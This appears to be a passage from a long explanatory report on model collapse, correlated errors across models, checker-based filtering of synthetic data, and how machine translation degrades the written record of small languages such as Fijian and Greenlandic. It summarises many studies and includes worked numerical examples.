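The source of the synthetic text also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on each other's output. In its theory, a model can train only on synthetic data without collapsing if all of that data comes from stable sources. For example, a Fijian model could learn from another model whose developers keep training it on real Fijian. Collapse becomes a risk when the sources themselves have drifted away from real data.

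### When more data stops helping

Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as developers add data and computing power. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how synthetic data change these laws, and tested their theory on an arithmetic task and on text generation with Llama 2. If a model's output leaves out everything below a certain frequency, the next model can't learn what is missing from that output, so its error eventually stops falling, however much of it developers add. They also found that the scaling curve can shift from one generation of models to the next and that models can "un-learn" skills.

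According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues' summary of the work, enough real data can prevent this, but no amount of purely synthetic data restores the original scaling. If a Fijian model never produces the verb *kania*, a developer won't find it even in a billion sentences sampled from that model.

Jarvis and colleagues use a theoretical model from a related paper by Dohmatob's group to illustrate how much more data might be needed when some of the training data are synthetic. With purely real data, cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many examples, say 10,000 instead of 1,000. If 10% of the data are synthetic, the same improvement takes 100,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the model has an adjustable setting for the quality of the synthetic data. The owners of a large English collection could probably find the extra examples, but a community with 10,000 sentences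 in total could not.

This can be consistent with the finding that synthetic examples help when real ones are very scarce. At first, extra examples of almost any kind reduce random error. The rare words and facts missing from synthetic data become the main problem once the model has learned the common patterns.

### Fluent text with fewer facts

A model's average error on ordinary text is a poor guide to whether it can still answer questions about particular facts. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured both. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, on mixtures of Wikipedia text and its own continuations, with 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic data. After each generation they asked it 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography, history and world religions.

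At one stage, the model still answered in the right format, often with high confidence, but got more answers wrong. Over roughly 14 generations, this stage began late with 25% synthetic data, around the middle with 50%, and early with 100%. Only the fully synthetic chain went on to produce incoherent text. In the 50% chain, for example, the fourth-generation model correctly answered a question about ancient Indian politics with a probability of 0.88, but the eleventh-generation model gave a wrong answer with a probability of 0.98.

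The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original model had already answered that question wrongly before the repeated training. None of the mixtures contained only real text, so some of the decline may come from repeated fine-tuning rather than from synthetic data. A 1-billion-parameter model also probably forgets more easily than a large one.

Keisha and colleagues then repeated the process with text about world religions and tested the model on that subject. Accuracy fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation instead of 0.84, roughly 15 times more slowly. Encouragingly, specialist text can protect specialist knowledge even when much of it is synthetic. But they tried this for only one subject, and the method requires text about that subject, which does not exist for much folk knowledge.

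Medical records provide a test with professional text and much more detail. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rewrite 4.6 million notes from American hospital databases. They then trained other programs to use the notes for tasks such as predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days and assigning the right diagnosis codes from a list of almost 8,000.

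After whole notes were rewritten once, predictions of readmission were about as good as with the originals, but the score for diagnosis coding fell from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then had a model rewrite its own output until each note had been rewritten five times. Readmission prediction still held steady, while diagnosis coding kept declining, sometimes by a large margin, but without a sudden collapse.

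The difference makes sense because a note contains many overlapping signs of how ill a patient is, and a program can predict readmission from whichever signs remain, while a diagnosis code may depend on one detail in one sentence. Similarly, a rewritten summary of a local deposit rule can lose the subsection number and the year of the rate but still be obviously about rental deposits.

Gemini models checked individual facts in 25 notes, and the results support the same conclusion. The originals supported about 90% of the statements in Llama's rewritten notes, but the rewritten notes contained only 59% of the original facts. For notes of more than 2,000 words, they contained only 31%. Someone who checked only whether each statement was true would have missed most of the damage. Rewriting the long notes in pieces of about 150 words raised the share of facts retained to 79%, but it also added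 a few more unsupported statements because the model could no longer see the surrounding context.

In these five rounds, the facts disappeared through repeated paraphrasing alone, without any training. The rewriting model stayed the same throughout, so this is not a full test of model collapse. The result is still relevant to the web, where people can ask a model to rewrite an article that another model has already rewritten.

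In the same study, adding synthetic rewrites to the real notes, instead of replacing them, raised the coding score for 391 rare diagnoses from 0.04 to 0.10. Each diagnosis appeared only ten times in the data. The rewrites gave the program more examples of each, and the correct answers still came from codes assigned by people. A score of 0.10 is still very low, but the result suggests that synthetic text can support rare knowledge when the originals and their labels are kept.

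### Eight definitions of collapse

Whether any of this counts as model collapse depends on the definition. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions, some of them conflicting, across 28 papers. Three define collapse as a rise in average error, whether sharp, of any size, or without limit. Four concern what the models produce: variety shrinks to nothing, whole clusters of data vanish or blur together, rare items disappear, or invented content appears. The last is a change in scaling laws. Later in 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* noted that the field still had no general definition.

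Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Definitions of collapse can shift even within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues defined early collapse as a loss of the tail. They then proved that error grows without limit in the bell-curve example, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean drifting away from its true value, not from vanishing tails. Shumailov and colleagues also repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on its own output. Its error rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later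 generations produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it never would have. Schaeffer and colleagues count this as collapse only in the sense of invented content, although the shift towards likely text also looks like a thinning tail.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results come from unrealistic conditions, above all replacing old data with model output. Developers of leading models keep their old data, add to it and get better at filtering. Under these conditions, the researchers expect that average error will not rise catastrophically or grow without limit. They also calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, even if each model trained only on the previous one's output.

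That estimate is for total collapse, where only a single outcome is left. By Seddik and colleagues' formula, a varied collection of 10,000 words would take at least around 10,000 generations to reach that point. But a word that appears once in the same collection has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation, so the concern in a small language is losing rare words rather than total collapse.

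Schaeffer and colleagues also predict that models will lose rare data, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly. They note that the harm often falls on particular groups.

### Does the comfort extend to small languages?

Jarvis and colleagues accept most of this analysis but object that it assumes plenty of real data, which many communities don't have. Frontier laboratories hold large collections of English from before machine-written text became common, and they can return to them if newer text proves unreliable. For many small languages, nobody assembled such a reserve in time, so accumulation can't protect the original text.

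Jarvis and colleagues add that collapse may look different in agglutinative languages such as Turkish and Swahili, which build long words out of many parts. These languages have many distinct word forms, each of them rare, so more of the language lies in the tail. But a model that learns the parts could build forms it has never seen. The researchers treat the question as open and suggest that how a model splits words into tokens could matter.

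To support their position, Jarvis and colleagues ran a small test with GPT-2. They measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on about 15,000 sentences from several languages that use the Latin alphabet. English and French had lower perplexity than Indonesian and Albanian, so the less common languages were further out in the tail of what GPT-2 can predict. When they mixed in sentences generated by GPT-2, perplexity fell for all the languages and their distributions began to overlap, with the less common languages shifting most. They interpret this as a sign that differences between languages are eroding.

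They call the result preliminary, but it is weaker than that word suggests. By their description, they did not retrain GPT-2 on the mixture, so no second generation learned from the first. A model usually predicts its own output well, so adding that output to the pool should lower the average perplexity even if no language is losing words. Swedish and Polish shifted more than the other languages, although both have far more digital text than most of the world's languages. The description of the experiment is also inconsistent. The main text gives 16,000 original sentences and 2,000 generated ones, while the caption gives 15,000 and 5,000 for each language.

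The mathematics supports their concern better than this test does. A direct experiment would start with real text in a small language and a list of rare forms and facts confirmed by native speakers. Researchers would then train several generations of models, adding each generation's output to the existing text, and count how many listed items each model could still produce correctly.

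## How shared bias builds up, and what filtering can repair

Chance can remove rare words even if every model copies its training text faithfully, but many errors aren't due to chance. A shared bias is an error that successive models, or a model and its checker, make in the same direction. If one model puts a deposit rate too high and another puts it too low, averaging their answers cancels part of the error, but if both write *kana* where Fijian needs *kania*, comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake.

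### How a small bias adds up

Suppose authentic Fijian text always uses the right verb, but each new model writes the wrong one two percentage points more often than its training text did. Call this extra error d. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the error rate grows by d every generation and reaches 20% after ten.

Now suppose that a fixed share a of each training set is authentic. Only the rest of the text carries the old bias forward:

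new bias = (1 − a) × old bias + d

The bias stops growing when the authentic text removes as much of it as each new model adds. This happens when the bias reaches d/a, where d is the bias each new model adds and a is the share of text that is authentic. With 50% authentic text, the bias settles at 2d, or four percentage points. With 5%, it settles at 20d, or 40 points.

If equal batches of model output accumulate alongside the old text instead, the bias after t generations is:

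d × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

| Training text | Bias after 10 generations | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | 10d | 100d | no limit |
| 5% authentic | 8.0d | 19.9d | 20d |
| Equal batches accumulate | 2.9d | 5.2d | no limit |
| 50% authentic | 2.0d | 2.0d | 2d |

Accumulation kept random error below 1.64 times its first value, but it puts no upper limit on bias. Because biases don't cancel the way random errors partly do, each new batch's contribution shrinks too slowly for the total to level off. In practice this hardly matters, because the bias would need more than 12,000 generations to reach 10d. Using a fixed 5% of authentic text does limit the bias, but leaves it far larger over any realistic period.

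Real biases do not follow the table exactly, because an error rate cannot exceed 100% and d can change as developers improve their models. But every figure in the table is a multiple of d, so halving the bias of each new model halves the final error.

### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from several companies would help if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less useful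 for checking each other.

Some of this agreement has causes other than shared bias. A tempting wrong option attracts people too, and a mistake in the answer key makes models that answered correctly appear to share an error.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested how shared errors affect a majority vote. They gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The models averaged about 75% correct. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer was sometimes outvoted.

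Manrique and colleagues also report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without a chance level for comparison, because a high rate of agreement is easy to reach on questions that only one or two models miss. The test caused some of the shared failures. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document the models never received, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)".

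The benefit of averaging can be calculated. If n forecasts have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation r, the average keeps this fraction of a single forecast's squared error:

r + (1 − r)/n

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Averaging three models with errors this correlated leaves 85% of a single forecaster's squared error, and averaging a thousand still leaves 77%. Averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 would leave 47%.

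Shared errors also turn up in subjects with thin records. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems to four models from different companies. All four were wrong on 172. If each model had missed a random 20%, they would have missed only about five together. In most of the shared errors, the models said a script had a feature that it lacked, and 44% of the shared errors concerned whether people had used the script for religion. The answer key came from Fukui's own database, and what counts as religious use is open to dispute, so the database may be wrong on some of these questions. Without the religion questions, 97 shared errors remain.

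### Why chains drift towards what learners expect

The bias model takes d as given. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, offers one explanation of where d comes from. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies learners who combine what they observe with a prior, which is how probable they considered each possibility beforehand. Over a long chain, the languages they learn come to reflect the prior rather than the language the first learner heard.

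Suppose a Fijian verb has two forms, but each learner starts out 80% sure that it has only one. Each learner sees one piece of evidence, which points to the teacher's rule 90% of the time. A learner who sees evidence for two forms goes from 20% to 69% sure that the verb has two, and adopts that rule 69% of the time. This is a sensible response to one piece of evidence, but the next learner sees only what this one produces.

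| Chance that the two-form rule survives | Evidence 90% reliable | Evidence 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 generation | 63% | 95% |
| After 10 | 20% | 63% |
| After 100 | 20% | 20% |

Better evidence slows the drift, but the chain still ends at the learners' prior of 20%. The true rule gets no extra weight for being true, because nobody in the chain goes back to a Fijian speaker.

An experiment in *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, 2007) found that people drift too. Participants learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within a few generations, they had settled on the simple rule that more of one means more of the other, whatever relationship the chain had started with.

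Neural networks only roughly resemble these ideal learners. A learner that always picks the most probable rule, instead of choosing rules in proportion to their probability, can exaggerate its prior. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, showed that a chain of learners can preserve what the first teacher knew, including any mistakes, if each training session is slightly longer than the last.

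Language models show a similar pull even without retraining. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence up to 50 times, giving them only the previous version each time. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they usually ended up repeating a short loop of sentences, which differed between models. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start". Llama-3.1-8B permanently dropped the "we" and alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". With more random word choice, the chains kept producing new sentences for longer.

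### Ten generations of tidier grammar

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* by retraining LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages to train the next. The researchers fine-tuned the original model each time, so that only the text could carry changes forward.

They tried keeping all the text, a random 70% of it, and the 70% that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored highest. LLaMA-2-13B scored passages on whether they supported correct answers to questions, were consistent and could be summarised faithfully. The table shows how regular the models' word forms were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

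| Language | At the start | After 10 generations, no filter | After 10, quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| German | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Turkish | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Without a filter, grammar became more regular in all three languages. Rare irregular forms disappeared first. By the third generation "wrung" had become "wringed", while the common form "went" was still right 94% of the time after ten generations. The replacements all follow the regular pattern, so this is a shared bias as well as a loss of rare forms. The bias would be easy to miss, because a text full of regular verbs can read well.

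The quality filter prevented 60% to 68% of the increase. It may have missed the rest because it tested whether a passage communicated its content, which a passage containing "wringed" still does, and a filter can't be relied on to catch errors it doesn't test for.

The random filter's results are for another property, how consistently English sentences with similar meanings share a structure. That score started at 0.41 and ended at 0.31 without a filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. So the quality filter helped because of which passages it kept, not because it kept fewer. Guo and colleagues also started a chain from artificially regular text with a score of 0.52. It ended at 0.33, close to the ordinary chain, as one would expect if the final score depends more on the learner than on the starting text.

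The models were small, and every generation trained only on synthetic text. The researchers call the link to iterated learning a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. German and Turkish have far more text than Fijian, so the experiment is weak evidence of how fast a small language would change.

### Stereotypes as a shared bias

Social stereotypes offer another test, because they push errors in a known direction. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 English biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model complete the openings of real biographies, trained it on the results, and repeated this for five rounds. After each round, they had it choose each real person's profession from two options and compared its accuracy for men and women.

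The typical gap within a profession rose from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points. By the end, the model recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female nurses, up from 9 points. In a control trained repeatedly on the human-written biographies instead, the overall gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, so repeated training alone does not explain the increase.

The pattern differed when the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples. The gap rose to 18.8 points and then fell back to 13.5. This fall was not a recovery, because a gap can also narrow when a model makes more mistakes about everyone. By then, the model's accuracy at recognising professions had fallen to 72%, and its score on a general knowledge test had dropped to about the level of guessing.

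Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before general ability declines, so it could serve as an early warning. But general knowledge also fell from 42% to 35% in the control, where the model trained only on human text. Much of the decline therefore came from repeated training, so it can't show when synthetic data began to do harm. The evidence that the gap grew is stronger, though it comes from one small model and one language.

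### What a checker has to do

A developer can try to remove errors before the next model learns them. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker passes 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 77% of the remaining answers are right. If the checker also passes 90% of the wrong answers, 54 right and 36 wrong remain, and the share of right answers stays at 60%.

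| Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 58 | 93% |
| 90% | 40% | 70 | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 60% |
| 60% | 90% | 72 | 50% |

Filtering multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by the pass rate of right answers divided by the pass rate of wrong ones. The last row shows what can happen when the checker shares the model's bias. A checker that has mostly seen *kana* may reject correct sentences with *kania* and pass the wrong ones, which makes the training data worse than it would be without a filter.

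Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a checker has to be in a simple task with two possible answers and unlimited data. If R is the share of right answers that pass and W the share of wrong ones, the next model learns the task perfectly as long as the first model's error rate is below:

1 / (1 + W/R)

The limit is the error rate at which exactly half of the kept answers are right. For the checker that passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the limit is 69%, so even a model that is usually wrong could produce useful training data. Above the limit, most of the kept answers are wrong, and the next model learns the opposite of the truth.

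This optimistic result assumes that errors are scattered at random. A Fijian model's errors may cluster on particular verbs, and correct examples of other verbs cannot offset them. A collection that is 77% correct overall can still be mostly wrong about the verb *kania*.

Feng and colleagues tested their theory on a mathematical task, finding the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space). Their model's first choice was accurate to within 1% in only 20% of cases, but its 50 most likely answers included an accurate one 60% of the time, so the model was producing good answers that it could not pick out. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original, while filtering the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy. Even a checker that let through about half of the wrong answers was roughly good enough for the new model to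 match the original.

In an experiment on news summaries, the researchers had Llama-2 write summaries and then chose which to keep for training. Choosing those closest to human-written summaries worked best. Surprisingly, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, keeping the ones to which Llama-3 assigned the highest probability was no better than choosing at random. Selecting by Llama-2's own probabilities worked better. This shows that a model can be good at a task without being good at selecting training data for it, though it doesn't test model judges in general, because Llama-3 wasn't asked to grade the summaries.

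A developer can estimate the two pass rates with little effort before any training. If linguists labelled 100 Fijian sentences as right and 100 as wrong, the developer could measure a 90% pass rate to within about six percentage points and a 40% rate to within about ten. The sample should include plenty of the rare forms, because a checker that rejects them could otherwise still score well on average.

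### Where repeated filtering leads

One round of filtering can help even if the checker is somewhat biased. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated rounds of generation, filtering and retraining in linear regression, with a checker that accepts an example if it is close enough to the checker's own prediction. Filtering helps at first by reducing random error. But each round also pulls the model towards the checker's own estimate, and with enough data per round the model ends up at that estimate, even if it is wrong.

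In an invented example, San Francisco's deposit rate is 4.2%, but the checker still uses last year's rate of 5.0%. The model's answer starts at 2.6%, and each round closes a fifth of the gap between its answer and the checker's.

| Round | Model's rate | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3.77% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 4.21% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 4.74% | 0.54 |
| Long run | 5.00% | 0.80 |

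The model is almost exactly right after five rounds, then gets worse. To stop at the best round, a developer would need to know the correct rate, and would then not need the checker. The final error is still half the original, because the checker started closer to the correct rate than the model did. If the model had started at 3.8%, the same process would have doubled its error.

In the theory, a stricter checker changes how fast the model moves but not where it ends up. Filtering more strictly is a natural response to poor data, but if the checker is wrong about Fijian verbs, keeping only the sentences it rates highest spreads the checker's mistakes sooner.

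Yi and colleagues saw early gains and later plateaus in practice too. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output, keeping the 10% that a checker rated most realistic. With a checker trained on 60,000 real digits, the image model came close to one trained on all 60,000 (a score of 21.2 against 17.6, where lower is better). Weaker checkers led to early plateaus or to decline. The improvement depended on the best checker's training data, which contained 120 times as many real images as the model's. That checker also tended to reject the kinds of digit that were harder to generate, so a similar filter could discard rare words that a language project hopes to preserve.

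In a second experiment, a small language model improved at summarising news over several rounds before levelling off. The checker compared each summary with one written by a person. A developer working in Fijian would rarely have human-written summaries, and if they did, they could train the model on them directly.

Linear regression has a single true answer, which language often lacks. The theory also uses authentic data only to train the first model, but developers can do better by adding authentic text in every round. If the deposit-rate model also got half of its training data from current notices, it would settle at about 4.33% instead of 5.00%. With only 5% from current notices, it would settle at about 4.83%, most of the way to the checker's error. These figures extend the invented example and are not results from the paper. However, an earlier paper, *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases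 in the Big Data Cycle* (2016), similarly found that when a filter chooses part of what a learner sees, the chain settles on a mixture of the learner's prior and the filter's bias.

A useful checker therefore needs information that the model lacks. A program that only compares a deposit rate with the city's current notice adds a great deal, while a second language model trained on much the same web pages may add little, however strict its instructions. The information needed to check a Secoya plant remedy may exist only in the memory of people who use it, in which case someone has to ask them, because filtering can't supply it.

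## Machine translation and the written record of small languages

Machine translation lets people publish in languages they can't read. Much of the resulting text is useful, but in a small language it can enter the written record before any speaker has checked it. Wikipedia is especially exposed to this problem because anyone can edit it and, for many small languages, it is one of the few public collections of text. According to *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (2022), almost all Wikipedia datasets for training language models included every article, whatever its quality.

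Suppose someone who speaks no Fijian translates an English article about fishing with a program that writes *kana* where Fijian needs *kania*, then posts the result on the Fijian Wikipedia. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, collects the article. A new model trains on it and becomes slightly more likely to make the same mistake. Another volunteer then uses that model to translate the next article. A Fijian speaker could catch the mistake at any point, but the process doesn't require one. The same could happen in a growing number of languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) extends machine translation to 1,600 languages, more than four times as many as have an active Wikipedia.

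### Greenlandic and Inuktitut

On 12 September 2025, the Wikimedia Language Committee, which rules on opening and closing Wikipedia's language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one. The notice, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, gives the reasons. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most of the articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs had produced some of the nonsense, and AI tools such as Google Translate later added more. The only active administrator, who has academic expertise in Greenlandic, had been deleting the nonsense but had no community to share the work.

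The committee acted on a risk of harm to the language. Its notice doesn't show that any model had learned from the bad articles, and closing the edition doesn't affect copies that developers had already downloaded.

Greenlandic was an extreme case, but other editions have similar problems. In September 2025, Jacob Judah reported estimates in *MIT Technology Review* that 40% to 60% of the articles in four African-language editions were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, more than two-thirds of the longer pages were partly machine-made. These figures are rough and measure different things. A page with one translated paragraph counts as partly machine-made, so the Inuktitut figure does not mean that machines wrote two-thirds of the text.

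*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that reported similar problems. The Yorùbá and Twi editions appeared to be written by non-native speakers, who left out accents and other marks the languages need. Speakers of several creole languages often could not understand sentences from their own Wikipedia until someone corrected the text by hand.

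Machine translation can be welcome despite these problems. The Language Secretariat of Greenland, in *Why is Oqaaserpassualeriffik necessary?*, argues that advanced language technology is the most effective safeguard against the early death of a language. On that view, Greenlandic needs better tools, along with people who can correct their output.

### When speakers correct the drafts

The best evidence in favour of machine translation also comes from Wikipedia. Its Content Translation tool shows volunteers the original article next to a machine-written draft, which they are supposed to correct before publishing. In January 2019, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, added Google Translate to the tool. In *The AI Democratization Paradox*, Zhu and Walker (2026) treated this as a natural experiment. Using records from 2017 to 2020, they compared 90 language editions that gained Google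 Translate during that time with 42 that did not, because Google did not yet support their languages.

By the last six months, Google Translate accounted for an estimated 119 additional translated articles per edition each month, a 139% increase over the earlier average of 85. Quality did not appear to decline. Volunteers deleted a smaller share of translated articles than before, and a quality score based on features such as references, sections and length rose slightly. The new articles drew as many readers as earlier translations, with about 80 to 90 views a month each. Editors also used the tool to fill gaps, translating biographies of women at twice the rate expected from the existing stock of articles.

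The gains went mostly to editions that already had many editors, readers or articles. Editions in the top tenth on any of these measures gained three to four times as much as those in the middle and more than ten times as much as the smallest. Zhu and Walker found that differences in the quality of Google's translations into each language did not explain the pattern. A plausible reason is that drafts need correcting, and large communities have more people who can do it. The share of translations made from English also rose from 68% to 81%.

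These findings are compatible with what happened in Greenlandic, because neither measure of quality requires anyone to understand the article. A page can have plenty of references and sections and still be gibberish. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Wikipedia Articles for Content Quality Assessment across Languages* (2024) describes a scoring model of this kind but evaluates it only on English and French. A low deletion rate is good evidence of quality where many speakers review new articles, but in an edition without speakers, bad articles survive because nobody recognises them.

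Zhu and Walker also excluded editions with fewer than 20 translations and those with sudden spikes that suggested bots or coordinated campaigns. This makes sense for measuring the effect of the tool, but it removes some of the editions where unchecked translation is most likely. Their data end two years before the release of ChatGPT and cover only articles made with the tool, which leaves out text pasted in from another program.

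Even before 2019, translated articles made up 15% to 20% of some small editions of the encyclopedia, such as those in Lao, Punjabi and Hakka Chinese. If volunteers who spoke the language corrected them carefully, readers gained a great deal that they would otherwise have lacked, but without that care, up to a fifth of an edition's articles may share the same faults.

### How much of the record is machine-made

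Developers collect far more text from the rest of the web than from Wikipedia. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Julia Kreutzer and colleagues had people inspect samples from 205 language collections in five public web datasets. At least 15 of the collections contained no usable text. Many of the faults were cruder than machine translation, such as text in the wrong language. For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Brian Thompson and colleagues looked for translated text and found sentences that appeared online in many languages, in versions poor enough to suggest that machines had written them. Such sentences made up a large part of the web text in less common languages.

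Those audits describe an older web, and newer ones give a mixed picture. The Yiddish audit by Katz and colleagues is unusually direct because they looked for translation in one language. Tatariya and colleagues used cruder methods on many more languages, running filters that developers normally use for messy web text on every non-English Wikipedia. The filters removed characters from the wrong writing system, as well as duplicate and near-duplicate articles.

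This eliminated 29% of the articles but only 12% of the text, because many of the discarded articles were short. Most were near-duplicates, often written by bots that filled in the same template with different names. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% to exact duplicates, many of which were just a single word meaning "Reference". A developer who counted articles would have greatly overestimated how much Yorùbá text there was to learn from.

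The size of a language was a poor guide to the quality of its Wikipedia. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much the filters removed. The top tier included 113 editions in the languages with the fewest resources, while the much larger Swedish and Vietnamese editions were in the third. But the filters catch a mistranslated article only if it duplicates another or uses the wrong script, so an edition could reach the top tier with thousands of unique articles that no speaker would accept.

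In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked three leading models from 2025 to tell human translations from machine translations without seeing the originals. The table shows the results for two sets of Swahili sentences.

| Model | Benchmark text: machine translations flagged | Benchmark text: human translations flagged | Conversational text: machine translations flagged | Conversational text: human translations flagged |
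|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 23% | 37% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 27% | 46% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 25% | 38% | 20% |

On the benchmark text, two of the three models flagged human translations as machine-made more often than they flagged actual machine translations. Claude did slightly better, flagging 23% of human translations and 27% of machine translations, but a developer could learn almost nothing about contamination from rates that close. The difficulty extended beyond Swahili, since the same models caught at most 30% of machine translations into English.

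The test was harder than some real audits because it compared machine translations with human translations rather than with text originally written in Swahili. Newer models may also do better. Smaller programs trained for the task were highly accurate on legislative text from familiar translation systems, but they missed many more machine translations when the system or the subject was new. They did considerably better with longer passages.

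Yemanberhan and colleagues also found that bad translations are easier to detect than good ones. An audit that looks for visible flaws will therefore tend to find the worst text and miss the most fluent text, even when it contains factual errors.

### From bad data to worse models

Even an accurate count of machine translations would not show how much they harm a model. In *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*, Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025) measured the harm from bad data more generally. They trained systems to translate from English into Sinhala and Tamil, and from Sinhala into Tamil, on 100,000 sentence pairs selected from the web. Then they cleaned the source collections, selected new pairs and trained the systems again.

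Removing duplicates raised one English-to-Tamil system's score by 18.6 points, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. Removing very short sentences and text in the wrong language also raised scores a lot, though removing short sentences barely helped Sinhala-to-Tamil translation. The cleaning mostly targeted repeated, untranslated and non-linguistic material, such as lists of part numbers, so the gains don't show what removing machine translations would do.

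The Wikipedia filters have the same limitation. Tatariya and colleagues report that models trained on the filtered articles mostly matched or beat models trained on the unfiltered editions, with the largest gains in the lowest-quality editions. Developers can therefore discard much of a low-quality edition with little or no loss in model performance, but the result is mainly evidence about duplicates.

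### The traces that translation leaves

Translated text can be grammatical and still differ from what speakers would write. Linguists call these differences translationese. Some are easy to miss because each sentence looks fine on its own.

English has one word for "we", while Fijian has six, which differ in whether they include the listener and in how many people they cover. *Keitou*, in the sentence about the fish, refers to a few people but not the listener. A program that translates one sentence at a time often lacks the context to determine who "we" refers to. Suppose the most common Fijian form is right in 60% of cases and the program always chooses it. In a collection of half authentic and half translated text, the other five forms would fall from 40% of uses to 20%. Most of the program's choices would be correct, and a linguist who checked sentences without their context would find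 nothing wrong.

*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes a real example from French, where a female president is a *présidente*. Translation systems that Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested in 2021 translated "president" as the masculine *président* disproportionately often, and the feminine plural, *présidentes*, disappeared in the experiments. This is the tail loss described earlier, but with bias as well as chance removing forms. Those systems are old, and French has plenty of authentic text from which a later model can relearn the word. A lost form would be harder to recover in a language with little authentic text.

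Vanmassenhove also cites a 2024 study in which machine translations followed the grammar of the source language more closely than human translations did. Another study found that language models sometimes make up Irish words by respelling English ones. Irish speakers do this too, so it takes someone who knows the language well to tell an ordinary borrowing from an invention.

Dialect is also vulnerable, because a translated collection inherits the subjects and style of its source. The English web pages that developers rate most highly are mostly formal and factual. Even a flawless translation of these pages would contain little everyday speech, and it would be more likely to explain American mortgages than Fijian fishing rights.

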